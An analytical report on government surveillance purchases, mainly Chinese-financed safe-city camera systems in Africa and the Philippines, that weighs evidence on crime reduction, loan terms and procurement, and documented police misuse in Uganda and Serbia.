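Even if Huawei's 46% figure were exactly right, it would not show that the cameras caused the fall in crime, because crime might have fallen without them. Measuring the cameras' effect requires an estimate of what would have happened in the same streets without them.

Crime in Nairobi had already fallen by 18% between 2013 and 2014, the year of the installation, and whatever caused that fall may have continued. Governments also tend to buy security equipment after an unusually bad year, and the next year is likely to be better anyway. Kenya recorded 31 terrorist incidents in 2013, 47 in 2014 and 30 in 2015. A seller could present the fall from 2014 to 2015 as a 36% reduction, although it only returned the count to about its 2013 level. Deaths from terrorism rose from 173 in 2014 to 205 in 2015, mostly because of a single attack on Garissa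 University.

Other things changed at the same time. The police told the press that cameras explained the fall in crime in Nairobi, according to Nation. But their annual report lists seven measures against crime, including community policing and more patrols, and cameras are not among them. The report mentions CCTV only as something to modernise in future. The safe-city project also included 7,600 police radios, a new mobile network for the police, and fast internet for 195 police stations, according to AidData, a US research group that tracks Chinese development finance. If the project did reduce crime, the radios may have contributed as much as the cameras.

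The Africa-China Reporting Project reported that Thomas Lynch, an industry analyst who visited Nairobi before and after the installation, considered the improvement in public safety undeniable. Lynch credited both the communications system and the video, and said people felt safer moving around the city. Feeling safer is a real benefit if it is widespread, but residents can feel safer for many reasons.

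Reported crime also depends on how many victims go to the police and how carefully officers record cases. In Kenya's Eastern region, reported crimes fell from 8,934 in 2013 to 6,064 and then rose to 10,431, though crime itself probably did not change that much. Nairobi, a city notorious for robbery, ranked only 38th among Kenya's 47 counties for reported crime per resident in 2015. Cameras may also make a seller's results look worse by revealing offences that nobody would have reported, so a rise in recorded crime, as in Mombasa, does not prove that the cameras failed.

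Researchers reduce these problems by comparing the area that has cameras with a similar area that doesn't. A common measure is the relative effect size:

effect = (a × d) / (b × c)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of crimes before and after in the area with cameras, and *c* and *d* are the same numbers for the comparison area. Suppose crime falls from 200 to 150 with cameras and from 200 to 180 without them. The effect is (200 × 180) / (150 × 200), or 1.2. Dividing 1 by 1.2 gives 0.83, so the area with cameras had about 17% fewer crimes than it would have had if crime there had fallen at the same rate as in the comparison area. A seller who looked only at the area with cameras would have claimed a 25% fall.

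The estimated effect on crime in Kenya depends heavily on the choice of comparison area. With the rest of Kenya as the comparison, Nairobi had about 45% fewer crimes in 2015 than expected, but Mombasa had only 1% fewer. The system may have worked only in Nairobi, or Mombasa may have received few of the cameras. It is also quite possible that something other than the cameras lowered Nairobi's total. The rest of Kenya is largely rural, which makes it a poor comparison for the capital. A fair test would compare Nairobi's camera districts with similar districts in the city that had no cameras.

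### What the research on ordinary cameras supports

The best evidence in the sellers' favour is *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019), which combined 40 years of evaluations. An earlier version for Sweden's national crime prevention council pooled 76 studies and found that cameras reduced crime by 13% on average, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought* (2018).

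How much cameras reduce crime depends heavily on the setting. Piza and colleagues found the largest and most consistent effects in car parks, and significant reductions in residential areas too. Car parks probably suit cameras because they have few entrances, and thieves there have time to notice a camera and consider the risk. Systems whose operators actively watched the screens did better than those that only recorded. Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Surveillance for crime prevention* adds that cameras worked better when combined with other measures. Better lighting or security guards would be examples.

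Assessments of the review differ. The McMaster Optimal Aging Portal's *CCTV surveillance found to be a key tool in crime prevention* gives it four stars out of five. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research for development policy, gives the review by Piza and colleagues a confidence rating of "low". Readers should therefore treat the 13% as approximate, though the rating does not imply that the true effect is zero.

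There are limits to how far this result applies to a safe-city project in Conakry or Blantyre, partly because much of the research comes from rich countries. *Private security and Closed-Circuit Television (CCTV) surveillance* (Welsh, Piza and colleagues, 2019), a related review by the same four authors, drew its studies from East Asia and the Pacific, Europe and Central Asia, and North America, with none from Africa or South Asia. The Youth Endowment Fund's *CCTV Technical Report* (2023) describes one large British evaluation of cameras in town centres, car parks, hospitals, housing areas and public transport, all under a Home Office funding scheme. A camera is also only useful against a crime in progress if someone can send a patrol, and police who lack vehicles or fuel may not be able to.

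The systems also differ. Forty years of evaluations mostly cover ordinary cameras with human operators, not face recognition or automatic alerts. AI could make cameras more effective. If active monitoring reduces crime, software that monitors thousands of feeds at once might extend it to places that can't afford enough operators. But it might equally overwhelm operators with false alerts. The reviews don't show which would happen, and sellers who cite them in support of face recognition are relying on evidence about a different product.

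Cost is the remaining difficulty. A 13% reduction may be well worth the price of a few cameras in a car park where thieves break into vehicles every night. It is less obviously worth $169.6 million, AidData's figure for the expected cost of the Kenyan project, when the same money could pay for street lighting or more police.

### Gunshot detection in Cape Town

Cape Town's experience shows that a city can run a system for years and learn little from it. In 2016 it adopted ShotSpotter, a US product that uses microphones on buildings and poles to locate gunfire and alert the police. The aim was to reduce gun violence and murders, according to Police Magazine's *Cape Town, South Africa Selects Shotspotter Gunfire Detection System* (2016). The maker, now called SoundThinking, says its sensors can detect nearly all gunshot incidents.

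Cape Town's first gunshot-detection system cost 32 million rand. Critics called it a waste in 2021, but the city replied that it had been effective (Mungadze, 2021, *City of Cape Town scoffs at R32m gun tech wastage claims*). The sensors returned in 2022 under a three-year contract worth 30 million rand (Mail & Guardian, 2022, *ShotSpotter redeployed on Cape Flats, detects 224 shots in first two weeks*). The council stopped using the system in mid-2026 and said it was reviewing whether to renew the contract.

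Cape Town reported that its gunshot sensors raised 3,893 alerts and counted 9,223 shots in the 2024/25 financial year, down roughly 30% from the previous year, according to allAfrica's *Did Cape Town's Gunshot Detection System Work?* (2026). The city also reported that more than half of the firearms its agencies recovered between April and June 2025 came from areas with sensors.

These figures show that the police received thousands of alerts and that there was a great deal of shooting, but not that the alerts prevented any of it. The 30% drop could mean fewer shootings, broken sensors, or gangs that had moved out of range. The firearms figure is also weak evidence, because the city put the sensors where gunfire was common and police would expect to recover many guns there anyway.

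There has been no independent public audit of the system's accuracy, false alerts, response times or effect on policing. Three researchers therefore conclude in an allAfrica analysis that the public doesn't know whether the system reduced gun violence. One of them, Grant Oosterwyk, also co-wrote *Postcolonial Transfer of Dragnet Surveillance* (Oosterwyk and Ciriello, 2026), which criticises officials and vendors for relying on "bare numerical authority". One example is the count of rounds fired, which sounds precise but doesn't measure the system's results.

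The analysis also cites Chicago, where the city's inspector general found that fewer than one in ten ShotSpotter alerts led to evidence of a gun crime. The rest were not necessarily false, because a gunman may take the cartridge cases and leave before the police arrive. Cape Town could have answered part of the question cheaply by having police fire test shots at known times and places to see how many the sensors caught, and by comparing the alerts with hospital records of gunshot wounds.

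### No evidence and evidence of no effect

Tech Digest's *Nigeria leads Africa in AI surveillance spending* reports that the IDS study found no compelling evidence that smart cameras had reduced terrorism or serious crime. The study also looked at court records, which did not show significant prosecutions based on the footage. Dean Yu, the head of Huawei Kenya, has claimed that safe cities increase conviction rates because video and vehicle tracking give the police better evidence, according to IT-Online. If that were happening on a large scale, court records should show it, though they could miss cases in which footage led police to a suspect who then confessed.

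The IDS researchers found "no compelling evidence" that the cameras work, but they had no official measurements of results. The purchases therefore fail the evidence half of the safety-washing test, though some of the systems may still work. A study would provide evidence of no effect if it could detect a worthwhile reduction in crime and found none.

Small pilots often record too few crimes to show whether the system worked, even when someone checks. Suppose a site has 100 crimes a year. If crimes occur independently, the totals for two years will typically differ by about 14, the square root of 200, through chance alone. A true fall of 13% would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 crimes a year, the typical chance difference is about 45, so the same 13% fall, now 130 crimes, would stand out. Real crime counts vary more than this because one gang may commit dozens of offences,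 so an evaluation needs even larger numbers.

A finding of "no significant change" at four sites may therefore prove nothing, and neither would a large fall in crime at one of them. Sellers and critics can both quote such results in their favour.

### What a buyer could demand before paying

A government has the most influence over a supplier before it signs. Rich cities already ask hard questions about such products: the City of Minneapolis' *Landscape of Municipal Analysis on Gunshot Detection Systems* describes how six US cities discussed or analysed theirs. A buyer with less money could require a fairly simple trial:

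1. The contract states which crimes the system should reduce, by how much and by when. "Public safety" is too vague to fail.
2. The police record crime in the same way at every candidate site for at least a year before installation, and a survey of residents picks up crimes that victims don't report.
3. The city chooses more sites than it can equip at first and draws lots to decide which get cameras. The others serve as the comparison and can have theirs later if the trial succeeds.
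4. Evaluators also count crimes in the surrounding streets, to see whether offenders have simply moved.
5. Some sites get ordinary cameras and others the AI functions, so that the buyer can see what the more expensive and intrusive option adds.
6. The command centre logs every alert, whether it was correct, how long the police took to arrive and what happened next.
7. An evaluator whom neither the supplier nor the police can dismiss publishes the results, including bad ones, and part of the price depends on them.

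The most important part of testing whether cameras reduce crime is choosing their sites by lot. If officials choose the worst streets, those streets will probably improve anyway, and if they choose the richest, the comparison will overstate the cameras' effect for a different reason. Random selection removes both problems if there are enough sites.

Such a trial delays the full system by a year or two, and a minister may find it hard to explain why a dangerous street lost the draw. But few cities can equip every street at once, so some residents have to wait under any plan. A more serious limit is that terrorist attacks are too rare for any city to measure a reduction in them. A buyer who gives terrorism as the reason for the purchase can still test how quickly the system finds volunteers who play suspects, and how often it misses them.

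Blantyre's four proposed sites are too few to detect a 13% change in crime. They could still show whether traffic moves faster and ambulances arrive sooner, since both are quick to measure. To test the public-safety claim, the regulator could list 40 junctions and markets, equip 20 chosen at random, and withhold the final payment until it had a year of results from all 40.

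## How the purchases are financed and contracted

Chinese safe-city systems are usually financed with a tied loan, which the borrower must spend on goods or services from the lender's country. A state-owned bank, such as China Eximbank or China Development Bank, lends the buyer's government most of the price, and a Chinese company builds the system. In the best-documented purchases, officials and legislators asked about cost, corruption and foreign hacking, but there is little sign that anyone with the power to stop the purchase asked what the police could do with the equipment. Norway and the European Union, which have paid for surveillance equipment as aid, gave that question little more attention.

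### How a tied loan works

Nigeria has reached the repayment stage of the loan for its police network. According to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $399.5 preferential buyer’s credit for Nigeria National Public Security*, the government signed a $470 million contract with ZTE in August 2010. Four months later, China Eximbank lent it $399.5 million, or 85% of the price, and Nigeria agreed to pay the remaining $70.5 million itself. The loan has a 20-year term and a fixed interest rate of 2.5%, with no principal due for the first seven years.

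These terms are much cheaper than ordinary borrowing. Economists measure the difference by the grant element, the share of a loan that amounts to a gift:

grant element = (loan − present value of repayments) / loan

A loan's grant element is the difference between its face value and what the future repayments are worth today, discounted at the interest rate the borrower would otherwise have paid. AidData puts the grant element of Nigeria's loan at 52.4%, or about $209 million. This reduces the effective cost of the contract to $261 million, so a rival supplier without cheap finance would have had to charge about 45% less for the same network.

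The result depends heavily on the discount rate. AidData's figure fits a rate of about 10%. At 5%, the gift shrinks to roughly 24% of the loan, and a rival's bid would have needed to be only about 21% cheaper. Whichever rate is right, a government needs competing bids to know whether a cheap loan makes up for a high price.

Governments have good reasons to accept such loans. DFRLab cites an African Development Bank estimate that the continent's infrastructure is underfunded by up to $107.5 billion a year. Fortune (2016) quoted Amos Kalunga of the Computer Society of Zambia as saying that African governments "have no money for telecom projects". A tied loan can give a police force radios, an emergency number and cameras within a couple of years for 15% of the price up front. A government that turned one down might get no network at all.

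This explains the borrowing better than it explains the lack of competition. A loan limited to Chinese suppliers still leaves several that could bid. ZTE and Huawei, for example, both build command centres. The long grace period also weakens the incentive to bargain. Nigeria's first principal repayment fell due in December 2017, more than two years after President Goodluck Jonathan, whose government signed the contract, left office.

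### Who could ask questions, and what they could see

At each stage of a purchase, somebody could ask whether the system is worth its price and what will protect the people it records.

| Stage | Who could ask | What they could see |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's proposal | The ministry that receives it | The supplier's own design and claims, usually with no rival design |
| Government request | Finance ministry, planning agency, any privacy regulator | The expected cost and list of functions, while both are still easy to change |
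| Policy-bank loan | The bank, the debt office, parliament if it must approve borrowing | The price, the repayment terms and the country's other debts |
| Contract | Procurement authority, rival companies, anti-corruption bodies | The contractor and the price, but no second price if there was no tender |
| Installation | Auditors, city councils, residents | Cameras and masts, but not the watch list or software settings unless auditors can enter the command centre |
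| Maintenance | Auditors, police managers | Which equipment works, and what parts and licences cost |
| Repayment | Debt office, central bank, parliament | The instalments due, years after anyone could change the system |

The order of the contract and the loan varies. Nigeria signed its contract first, so the supplier and the price were already settled when the bank committed its money. The bank is also unlikely to ask about rights. DFRLab notes that China attaches economic conditions to its aid but not political ones such as democratic reform. The best time to ask about safeguards is therefore when the government makes its request, but officials outside the buying ministry may not yet know about the proposal.

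### Surveillance inside a larger package

In 2019 Kenya agreed to borrow $172.7 million from China for Konza, a planned technology city. The ICT ministry and Huawei conceived the project together, according to Data Center Dynamics, so the future contractor helped define what the government needed. The package contains a national data centre, a communications network, government cloud services, and a safe-city and traffic system.

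Bundling can save money, because one data centre serving several ministries costs less than a separate one for each. But a legislator who wants online public services has to accept the cameras too, and a single price for the package hides what the cameras cost. Storing government records and police video together would also make it easier to connect them later. The published list of components does not show whether the police would have access to other ministries' databases.

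The safe-city part had little obvious purpose at that point. In December 2018 Reuters had found that Konza consisted of one unfinished eight-storey building, so there was hardly any crime or traffic for the system to reduce.

Italy financed part of the same city in a similar way, with a loan of about $400 million for roads, water and sewerage that an Italian company would build. The Italian loan raises the same question about value for money as the Chinese one, but far fewer about rights, because it pays for basic infrastructure rather than technology that can be used to track journalists.

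In Guinea, the published accounts do not make clear how many agreements there are. ADF reports that the transitional council, which acts as the legislature, signed a $56 million agreement on 13 March 2026, but does not name the lender or the contractor. Imedias reported a framework agreement with Huawei for a similar sum, €50 million, so the two may be stages of one purchase. The council was in a position to demand the guarantees that civil society was waiting for, but neither account mentions any condition on how the police may use the system.

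### Zambia cancels a contract and revives it

Zambia's home affairs ministry signed a $210 million safe-city contract with ZTE in January 2013, according to AidData's *China Development Bank provides $178.5 million loan for Safe City Project*. ITWeb Africa's *Zambia cancels $210mn CCTV contract* (2013) reported that the ministry had awarded the contract directly, without an open tender. The cameras were meant to help with crime and traffic in the capital, Lusaka. The ministry also planned to link driving licences to bank accounts so the system could collect fines automatically.

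The African Parliamentarians' Network Against Corruption objected that other companies had offered lower prices. Its chairperson, Cornelius Mweetwa, said the sums involved "smelt of corruption", according to HumanIPO. In September 2013 the home affairs minister, Edgar Lungu, ended the contract "for now" and referred it to the Anti-Corruption Commission and the auditor general. The reported grounds for cancellation all concern procurement rather than the plan to take money from drivers' accounts, under which a misread number plate could have cost the wrong person a fine.

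In April 2015, three months after Lungu became president, a deputy minister announced that the government would reopen bidding for the project. In March 2016 South Korea's export-import bank agreed to lend $41.5 million over 25 years for cameras in Lusaka, according to TXF's *Zambia eyes CCTV project after Kexim loan* (2016). A Zambian minister called the terms "highly concessional" in ITWeb Africa's *Zambia secures US$41.5-million loan for CCTV initiative*. The loan was a fifth of the price of the ZTE project, but it was for the capital alone, whereas ZTE's system came to include police radio across the country. It is unclear whether Zambia ever drew on the Korean loan.

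In October 2016 China Development Bank lent Zambia $178.5 million, 85% of $210 million, towards a new contract with ZTE. AidData consulted 18 sources, seven of them official, but could not find the interest rate or repayment period. Without those terms, outsiders cannot work out the grant element or judge whether the loan was cheap.

The government also borrowed $78.6 million for the project from Citibank's UK branch in 2017. The two loans total about $257 million, $47 million more than the reported price. AidData does not explain the difference. The second loan may have covered costs outside the ZTE contract or replaced part of the first.

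Construction started in December 2017. A parliamentary committee found the project was still at an early stage in June 2019, and it missed its completion date of November 2020. By August 2022 a new government had halted pending digital projects to avert a debt crisis. It exempted this one because the work was 98% complete, according to ITWeb Africa's *Zambia presses ahead with controversial US$210m CCTV camera project* (2022). The new home affairs minister, Jack Mwiimbu, said the price was too high and his government would never have considered the project.

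Mwiimbu nevertheless opened the national command centre. Lusaka Times reported that the project also included 11 regional command centres, 36 communication towers and police radio in 116 districts, but that only four districts had street cameras. An evaluation was due to follow. The 2013 cancellation was the strongest action any official took in these cases, but the supplier stayed the same and, judging by the published figures, so did the price.

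### The Philippines sets planning conditions

The Philippine interior department also chose a Chinese contractor, but it had to satisfy a planning agency before it could borrow, as AidData's *China Eximbank provides $257.9 million preferential buyer’s credit for Phase 1* describes. (The loan was for $275.9 million; the title transposes two digits.) The department planned about 12,000 cameras, with command centres to connect the police, the fire service, the prison service and the national emergency number. In November 2018 it signed a $396.8 million contract with China International Telecommunication Construction Corporation, with Huawei supplying equipment. The department expected crime to fall by 15%.

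A committee of the National Economic and Development Authority had approved the first phase in January 2018, with conditions. In July 2019 it told the department to produce three things before the loan could go ahead:

- a permit for the radio frequencies, with their cost;
- signed agreements with the local governments that would take part;
- information on how the system would connect with transport projects that had security features.

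The requirement for local agreements narrowed the project. In March 2020 the committee's cabinet-level body told the department to proceed only with the local governments that had signed. Sixteen had, which left out Davao City and Makati. In June 2021 the Philippine government signed a loan agreement with China Eximbank for $61 million less than it had applied for. Each city could also ask questions before joining. But none of the conditions that AidData lists covers privacy or who may search the footage.

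Legislators were mainly worried about China. Senator Ralph Recto called for an inquiry in January 2018, citing allegations of hacking and espionage against Huawei. A year later he said that the 2019 budget bill would bar money for public surveillance projects whose suppliers posed a serious security risk. The interior secretary, Eduardo Año, replied that Filipinos would run the system without Chinese advisers or technicians. This addressed the fear of espionage but did not protect against misuse by the Filipino police.

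In May 2022 an interior undersecretary, Epimaco Densing III, announced that the project had stopped indefinitely because it lacked access to funds. AidData could not establish whether the loan had been suspended or cancelled and continued to list the project as under way. The loan would have covered only 70% of the contract, so the government needed about $121 million from elsewhere. The budget restrictions may have made that money hard to find. There is no evidence that the planning conditions or concern for residents' rights stopped the project.

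The Philippines was more open than Zambia about the debt. The full loan agreement is public and sets interest at 2% over 20 years, with a seven-year grace period and two fees of 0.3%. AidData calculates a grant element of 41%, but under the guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) it classes the loan as other official finance, not official development assistance. AidData's *Zambia 2000 2023 China Development Finance Profile* explains that a Chinese state loan counts as aid only if it has soft terms and the project's main purpose is the recipient's development. A loan that primarily promotes the lender's exports does not qualify.

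### Nigeria pays for a network that fell idle

Nigeria's $470 million paid for a police telephone network with room for 1.5 million lines, video conferencing, police databases, an emergency-call system and about 2,000 solar-powered cameras in Abuja and Lagos. IDS gives the same figure for Nigeria's spending on smart-city surveillance. If both figures refer to the same spending, the largest national sum in the African total went mostly on a police communications system from 2010.

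ZTE finished the work in about 2012, but the network lay idle for years because it was expensive to run. Vandals damaged it badly. According to AidData, the News Agency of Nigeria reported that almost all the video equipment had either been removed or been destroyed in road accidents. The government announced in 2018 that it would revive the system.

Nigeria took out a 20-year loan for the equipment in its ZTE CCTV network. In April 2026 a committee of the country's House of Representatives asked ZTE whether the network worked, and the company's representative, Irene Momoh, could not say. She said that ZTE's maintenance agreement had lasted three months, with an extension to six, and that the government had then failed to fund the system (ChapiOdekina, 2026, *Reps halt payments to ZTE over $460m CCTV project*).

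Committee members said that official documents listed installations in Edo State that nobody could find. They demanded records that a buyer normally collects at handover: an inventory, the location of every installation and the names of 456 Nigerians who had reportedly learned to operate the system.

The committee also ordered the central bank to stop paying ZTE. A central bank official advised the committee to send the order through the accountant-general, and said that ZTE was due to receive $15.37 million under the loan repayment arrangement. That is one twenty-sixth of the loan, the amount due every six months if Nigeria repays the principal evenly over 13 years. China Eximbank had paid out the whole loan by the end of 2020, so the money is probably owed to China Eximbank. If so, withholding it would put Nigeria in default without costing ZTE anything.

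By the end of 2020, Nigeria had paid $92 million in principal and $89 million in interest. The last instalment is due in September 2030, about 18 years after ZTE finished the network.

Investigators have struggled to establish basic facts about Nigeria's Abuja camera scheme. allAfrica's *Nigeria* describes a $600 million credit facility with a ten-year grace period, of which $460 million was for the cameras, whereas AidData gives a $399.5 million loan with a seven-year grace period. A commentary published on allAfrica complained that the House's inquiry was its third and that neither earlier one had issued a report. Courts had also authorised investigations in 2014 and 2019. *Nigeria Probes US$460M Abuja Camera Scheme* (Diarra, 2026) reports that the House was still investigating on 10 November 2026.

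### Dependence on the supplier

A buyer can also lose control of a system while the supplier is still maintaining it. In 2012, before Huawei built its network in Nairobi, Kenya bought traffic and security cameras for the city centre from another Chinese company, Nanjing Les Information Technology, for about $3.8 million. DFRLab reports that the auditor-general later found that senior staff who went to China for training on the system had spent the visit inspecting parts. The control-room manual was in Chinese, the police could not operate the control room, and the contractor handled the upkeep. Most of the cameras in the business district stopped working within months.

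Face-matching software makes a police force dependent on its supplier for a long time. Cameras from different makers can often share a network, but one company's face-matching software generally cannot use the vectors that another company's software produced. A force that changes supplier has to process its whole watch list again and may have to rebuild the links to its other databases. The original supplier can therefore charge more for upgrades than it could in a competitive market.

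Chinese banks increasingly lend for maintenance as well as construction, according to Nyabiage. Maintenance loans could prevent the kind of collapse that Nigeria suffered. They also mean that a government may borrow again from the same country to keep the same company's equipment running.

### Norwegian aid and phone extraction in Serbia

Western governments have financed police surveillance too. Between 2017 and 2021, Norway paid for forensic equipment for Serbia's interior ministry, including tools from the Israeli company Cellebrite that unlock mobile phones and copy their contents. Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* puts the project's value at at least $678,688. The project was meant to help Serbia fight organised crime and meet the requirements for joining the European Union. The United Nations Office for Project Services (UNOPS) chose the specifications and bought the equipment.

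Unlike the tied loans, this purchase was funded by a grant, followed what UNOPS said was an open international competition, and came under a Norwegian development policy that required attention to human rights. Norway stopped the delivery in August 2018, when its embassy warned that sensitive data might fall into the wrong hands. UNOPS explained that the concern was information security at the ministry. After the ministry promised to cooperate on this, the embassy let the delivery go ahead, and UNOPS handed over the equipment in June 2019. The ministry later had the specialised training cancelled.

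Amnesty International examined the phones of more than a dozen people who suspected interference and found that the authorities had used Cellebrite's tools against activists and journalists. In February 2024, traffic police stopped one of the journalists, Slaviša Milanov, and took him to a station for alcohol and drug tests. While he was being questioned, someone unlocked his phone, apparently with a Cellebrite tool, and installed spyware called NoviSpy, which Amnesty International attributes to Serbia's security agency, the BIA. Google confirmed that the program was malicious and removed it from other infected phones.

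Project records indicate that Norwegian money was essential in setting up the Serbian interior ministry's system for extracting data from phones. The evidence does not show that the police used the particular devices Norway donated. Serbia also bought Cellebrite licences itself, and the donation went to the ministry, not to the security intelligence agency (BIA). Amnesty International could not establish whether Norway or UNOPS had assessed the risk to human rights. When asked about this, UNOPS pointed to its procurement rules and to the renewed accreditation of Serbia's forensic laboratories.

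Norway's deputy foreign minister, Maria Varteressian, called the findings "alarming and, if correct, unacceptable", according to BusinessWorld. The foreign ministry said it expected UNOPS to investigate.

Cellebrite (2024) initially replied that its products neither install malware nor carry out real-time surveillance. This is consistent with Amnesty International's account, in which the police used one product to open the phone and another to spy on its owner. In February 2025 the company announced that it had stopped "the relevant customers" from using its products, but did not name them. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) called for a halt to all further exports of such technology until Serbia had effective, independent oversight.

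Two months after the suspension, the interior ministry bought more than 30 Cellebrite licences under a four-year contract with a Belgrade reseller, according to the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital-rights group. Cellebrite had not said whom it had cut off, so outsiders cannot tell whether the purchase broke the suspension or fell outside it. NoviSpy also remained in use. *Large group of Serbian opposition, activist figures targeted with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reported at least two newly confirmed cases in September 2026, though without evidence that Cellebrite's tools were involved.

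The Norwegian donation does not count as safety-washing under the three tests, because a tool for extracting data from phones fits the aim of fighting organised crime. The donation still needed safeguards. Montenegro, like Serbia, has received such help. The SHARE Foundation reports that Montenegro's police obtained the same tool with support from the local mission of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Statewatch's *EU and UK spent millions on Israeli phone cracking tech despite risks* (November 2026) described limited safeguards for fundamental rights in EU and British spending on Cellebrite's products.

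### EU migration money for African security forces

The EU created its Emergency Trust Fund for Africa in 2015 to address the causes of irregular migration, and drew 73% of the money from its main development fund. Some projects gave governments surveillance equipment or biometric databases. Six civil-society groups complained that one project in Niger supplied drones, cameras, surveillance software, a wiretapping centre and a device that identifies nearby mobile phones. They said the authorities were cracking down on activists at the time.

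The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission assessed the human rights impact*, of November 2022, examined whether the Commission had properly assessed the risks of such projects before approving them. The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, concluded that the Commission could not show that it had. She did not decide whether the EU should have supplied the equipment or whether anyone had misused it.

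The Commission argued that no rule obliged it to carry out a human rights assessment, that experts reviewed each proposal, and that it could suspend funding if a partner government violated rights. O'Reilly's staff reviewed 20 projects and found only three whose planning documents identified a specific human rights risk and proposed a way to reduce it. Most of the risk sections dealt with logistics. The committee that approved projects could have as little as five working days to study the documents. O'Reilly noted that suspending funding comes after the harm and did not seem possible for transfers of technology.

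O'Reilly suggested that future trust-fund proposals should include a separate human rights assessment, with measures to reduce any risks. This would help before approval, but the EU would still not know what happened afterwards. The Commission had said it had no mandate to monitor how partner countries used the tools once a project ended, and eight months after O'Reilly's decision the army overthrew Niger's elected government.

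## What security forces have done with the systems

Ugandan police said in November 2020 that they were using street cameras, number-plate readers and face recognition to find people after opposition protests. The evidence from other countries is less direct. Two statistical studies find that China sells surveillance AI disproportionately to less democratic governments, and that online repression rises after autocracies receive Huawei projects. Neither study measures how police use street cameras.

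| Place | Stated purpose | System | Reported use | Who reports it | Strength of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | Cutting crime | Huawei cameras, plate readers and face recognition | Finding suspects after the 2020 protests | The police | Strong for the use, weak on how many arrests depended on it |
| Zimbabwe | Crime prevention and modernisation | Face recognition and smart-city cameras | Identifying activists and protesters | A co-editor of the IDS study | Moderate to weak |
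| Mozambique | Crime prevention and modernisation | Smart cameras | Placement in opposition areas | The same co-editor, as something "reportedly" done | Weak |
| Davao City, Philippines | Public safety | IBM command centre | Anti-drug policing; allegedly also political intelligence and killings | Officials for the policing, an anonymous consultant and activists for the rest | Strong for the policing, weak for the rest |
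| Philippines, national project | Fighting crime and terrorism | About 12,000 planned cameras | None | Activists who feared abuse | No abuse shown |

### Uganda after the 2020 protests

Uganda's government had paid Huawei at least $126 million for the cameras by 2019, according to a Quartz Africa article in AI Incident Database's *Uganda is using Huawei’s facial recognition tech to crack down on dissent* (2020). The police promised that the cameras would reduce crime, but Ingrid Turinawe, a leader of the largest opposition party at the time, called the project "just a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us" in BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019).

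Greater Kampala alone had 83 monitoring centres and 522 operators, according to a tweet by President Yoweri Museveni quoted in Privacy International's *Huawei infiltration in Uganda*. The police chief told Museveni that the force planned to link the cameras to tax, national identity and immigration records. The second phase was to cover 2,319 municipalities and towns but included only 20 face-recognition cameras. Police can also run face recognition on footage from ordinary cameras, so having only 20 of these cameras does not limit how many faces they can search.

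On 18 November 2020, two months before a general election, Ugandan security forces arrested the presidential candidate Robert Kyagulanyi, the singer known as Bobi Wine. Protests followed, and security forces killed 54 people, according to Human Rights Watch's *One Year Later, No Justice for Victims of Uganda’s Lethal Clampdown* (2021). A few days later, the police spokesman, Fred Enanga, told journalists that commanders had stepped up efforts to identify "protesters and looters" and that detectives were using public and private cameras, plate readers and face recognition. New Vision's *Over 800 held as police intensifies hunt for rioters* reported that the police had arrested 836 suspects and charged 362 of them.

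This is good evidence because it comes from the force that used the system. But the police had a motive to exaggerate, since people are less likely to protest if they think the cameras will find them afterwards. Enanga did not say how many of the 836 arrests depended on footage. The Independent's *Forty captured on CCTV cameras arrested for attacks on police officers* reports that security teams reviewed recordings and traced 40 people suspected of attacking police officers. That is about one in 20 of those arrested, though the police may have traced others later. Officers can also review recordings without any AI.

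The police described one arrest in more detail. Two men were accused of hitting a policewoman with a hammer, and a police spokesman said of one of them that "the system detected him" when he came to work the next day. But Daily Monitor's *How police tracked man with a hammer* also reports that video of the attack had spread on social media and that the man had returned to his usual workplace, so someone could have recognised him without software. He denied striking the officer and led police to the second man, who they say confessed. The Independent had reported that the video showed the first man using the hammer. If the confession is genuine, that report was wrong, although the footage did lead police to someone who was there.

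The arrests of opposition campaigners in Kalangala six weeks later fit the system's stated purpose less well than the investigation of attacks on police officers. The UG Post's *Police finishes interviewing Kalangala NUP suspects* reports that CCTV analysts helped to question suspects "caught on surveillance videos" and through intelligence leads. Police had arrested 90 people on 30 December. The allegations included incitement to violence, but also inconsiderate road use and acts likely to spread an infectious disease, which police could have alleged at almost any election rally during the pandemic. The article is a police account in a small outlet, and it does not identify the cameras as Huawei's.

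The police did not show the same interest in identifying officers who had fired on the crowds. When journalists asked Enanga whether any officers who shot unarmed civilians had been arrested, he did not answer and instead listed the situations in which police may use live bullets. The police choose whom to search for with the cameras, which could presumably help to identify officers with rifles as well as people throwing stones.

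A Wall Street Journal investigation, reported by BusinessLIVE, found that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan intelligence officials crack Kyagulanyi's encrypted messages. Police then swarmed a concert where opposition figures had planned to appear. Huawei denied the allegations. Even if they are accurate, they show technicians helping with a targeted interception, not with face recognition in the street.

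### Zimbabwe and Mozambique

In 2018 Zimbabwe's government signed a deal with the Chinese company CloudWalk for a face-recognition system for its police and security forces, according to *African networks, smartphones* by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. MERICS quotes a local outlet's complaint that the government was sending Zimbabweans' faces to China so that Chinese AI could "learn to see black faces". The photographs were valuable to CloudWalk because developers had trained most such software on white and East Asian faces. Using the photographs this way raises a privacy problem even if the police never misuse the system.

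Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the IDS study, told CIVICUS that Uganda and Zimbabwe both use AI surveillance to suppress dissent. He said the authorities identify and monitor activists, opposition leaders and protesters, even after protests have ended. Ugandan police statements support part of this, but for Zimbabwe he cited no date, arrest or official confirmation in the interview. Three years earlier, Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe is building a Big Brother surveillance state* (2023) had reported that activists feared such use. Political use is plausible in Zimbabwe because the country represses its opponents, but outsiders cannot yet check it as they can in Uganda.

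Gulf companies are also involved in Zimbabwe's urban projects. President Emmerson Mnangagwa launched the first $500 million stage of Zim Cyber City, near Harare, in partnership with Mulk International of Dubai. While the city was still under construction, The Star published *Zimbabwe's cyber city* (2023), on whether it would be an "urban utopia or surveillance menace".

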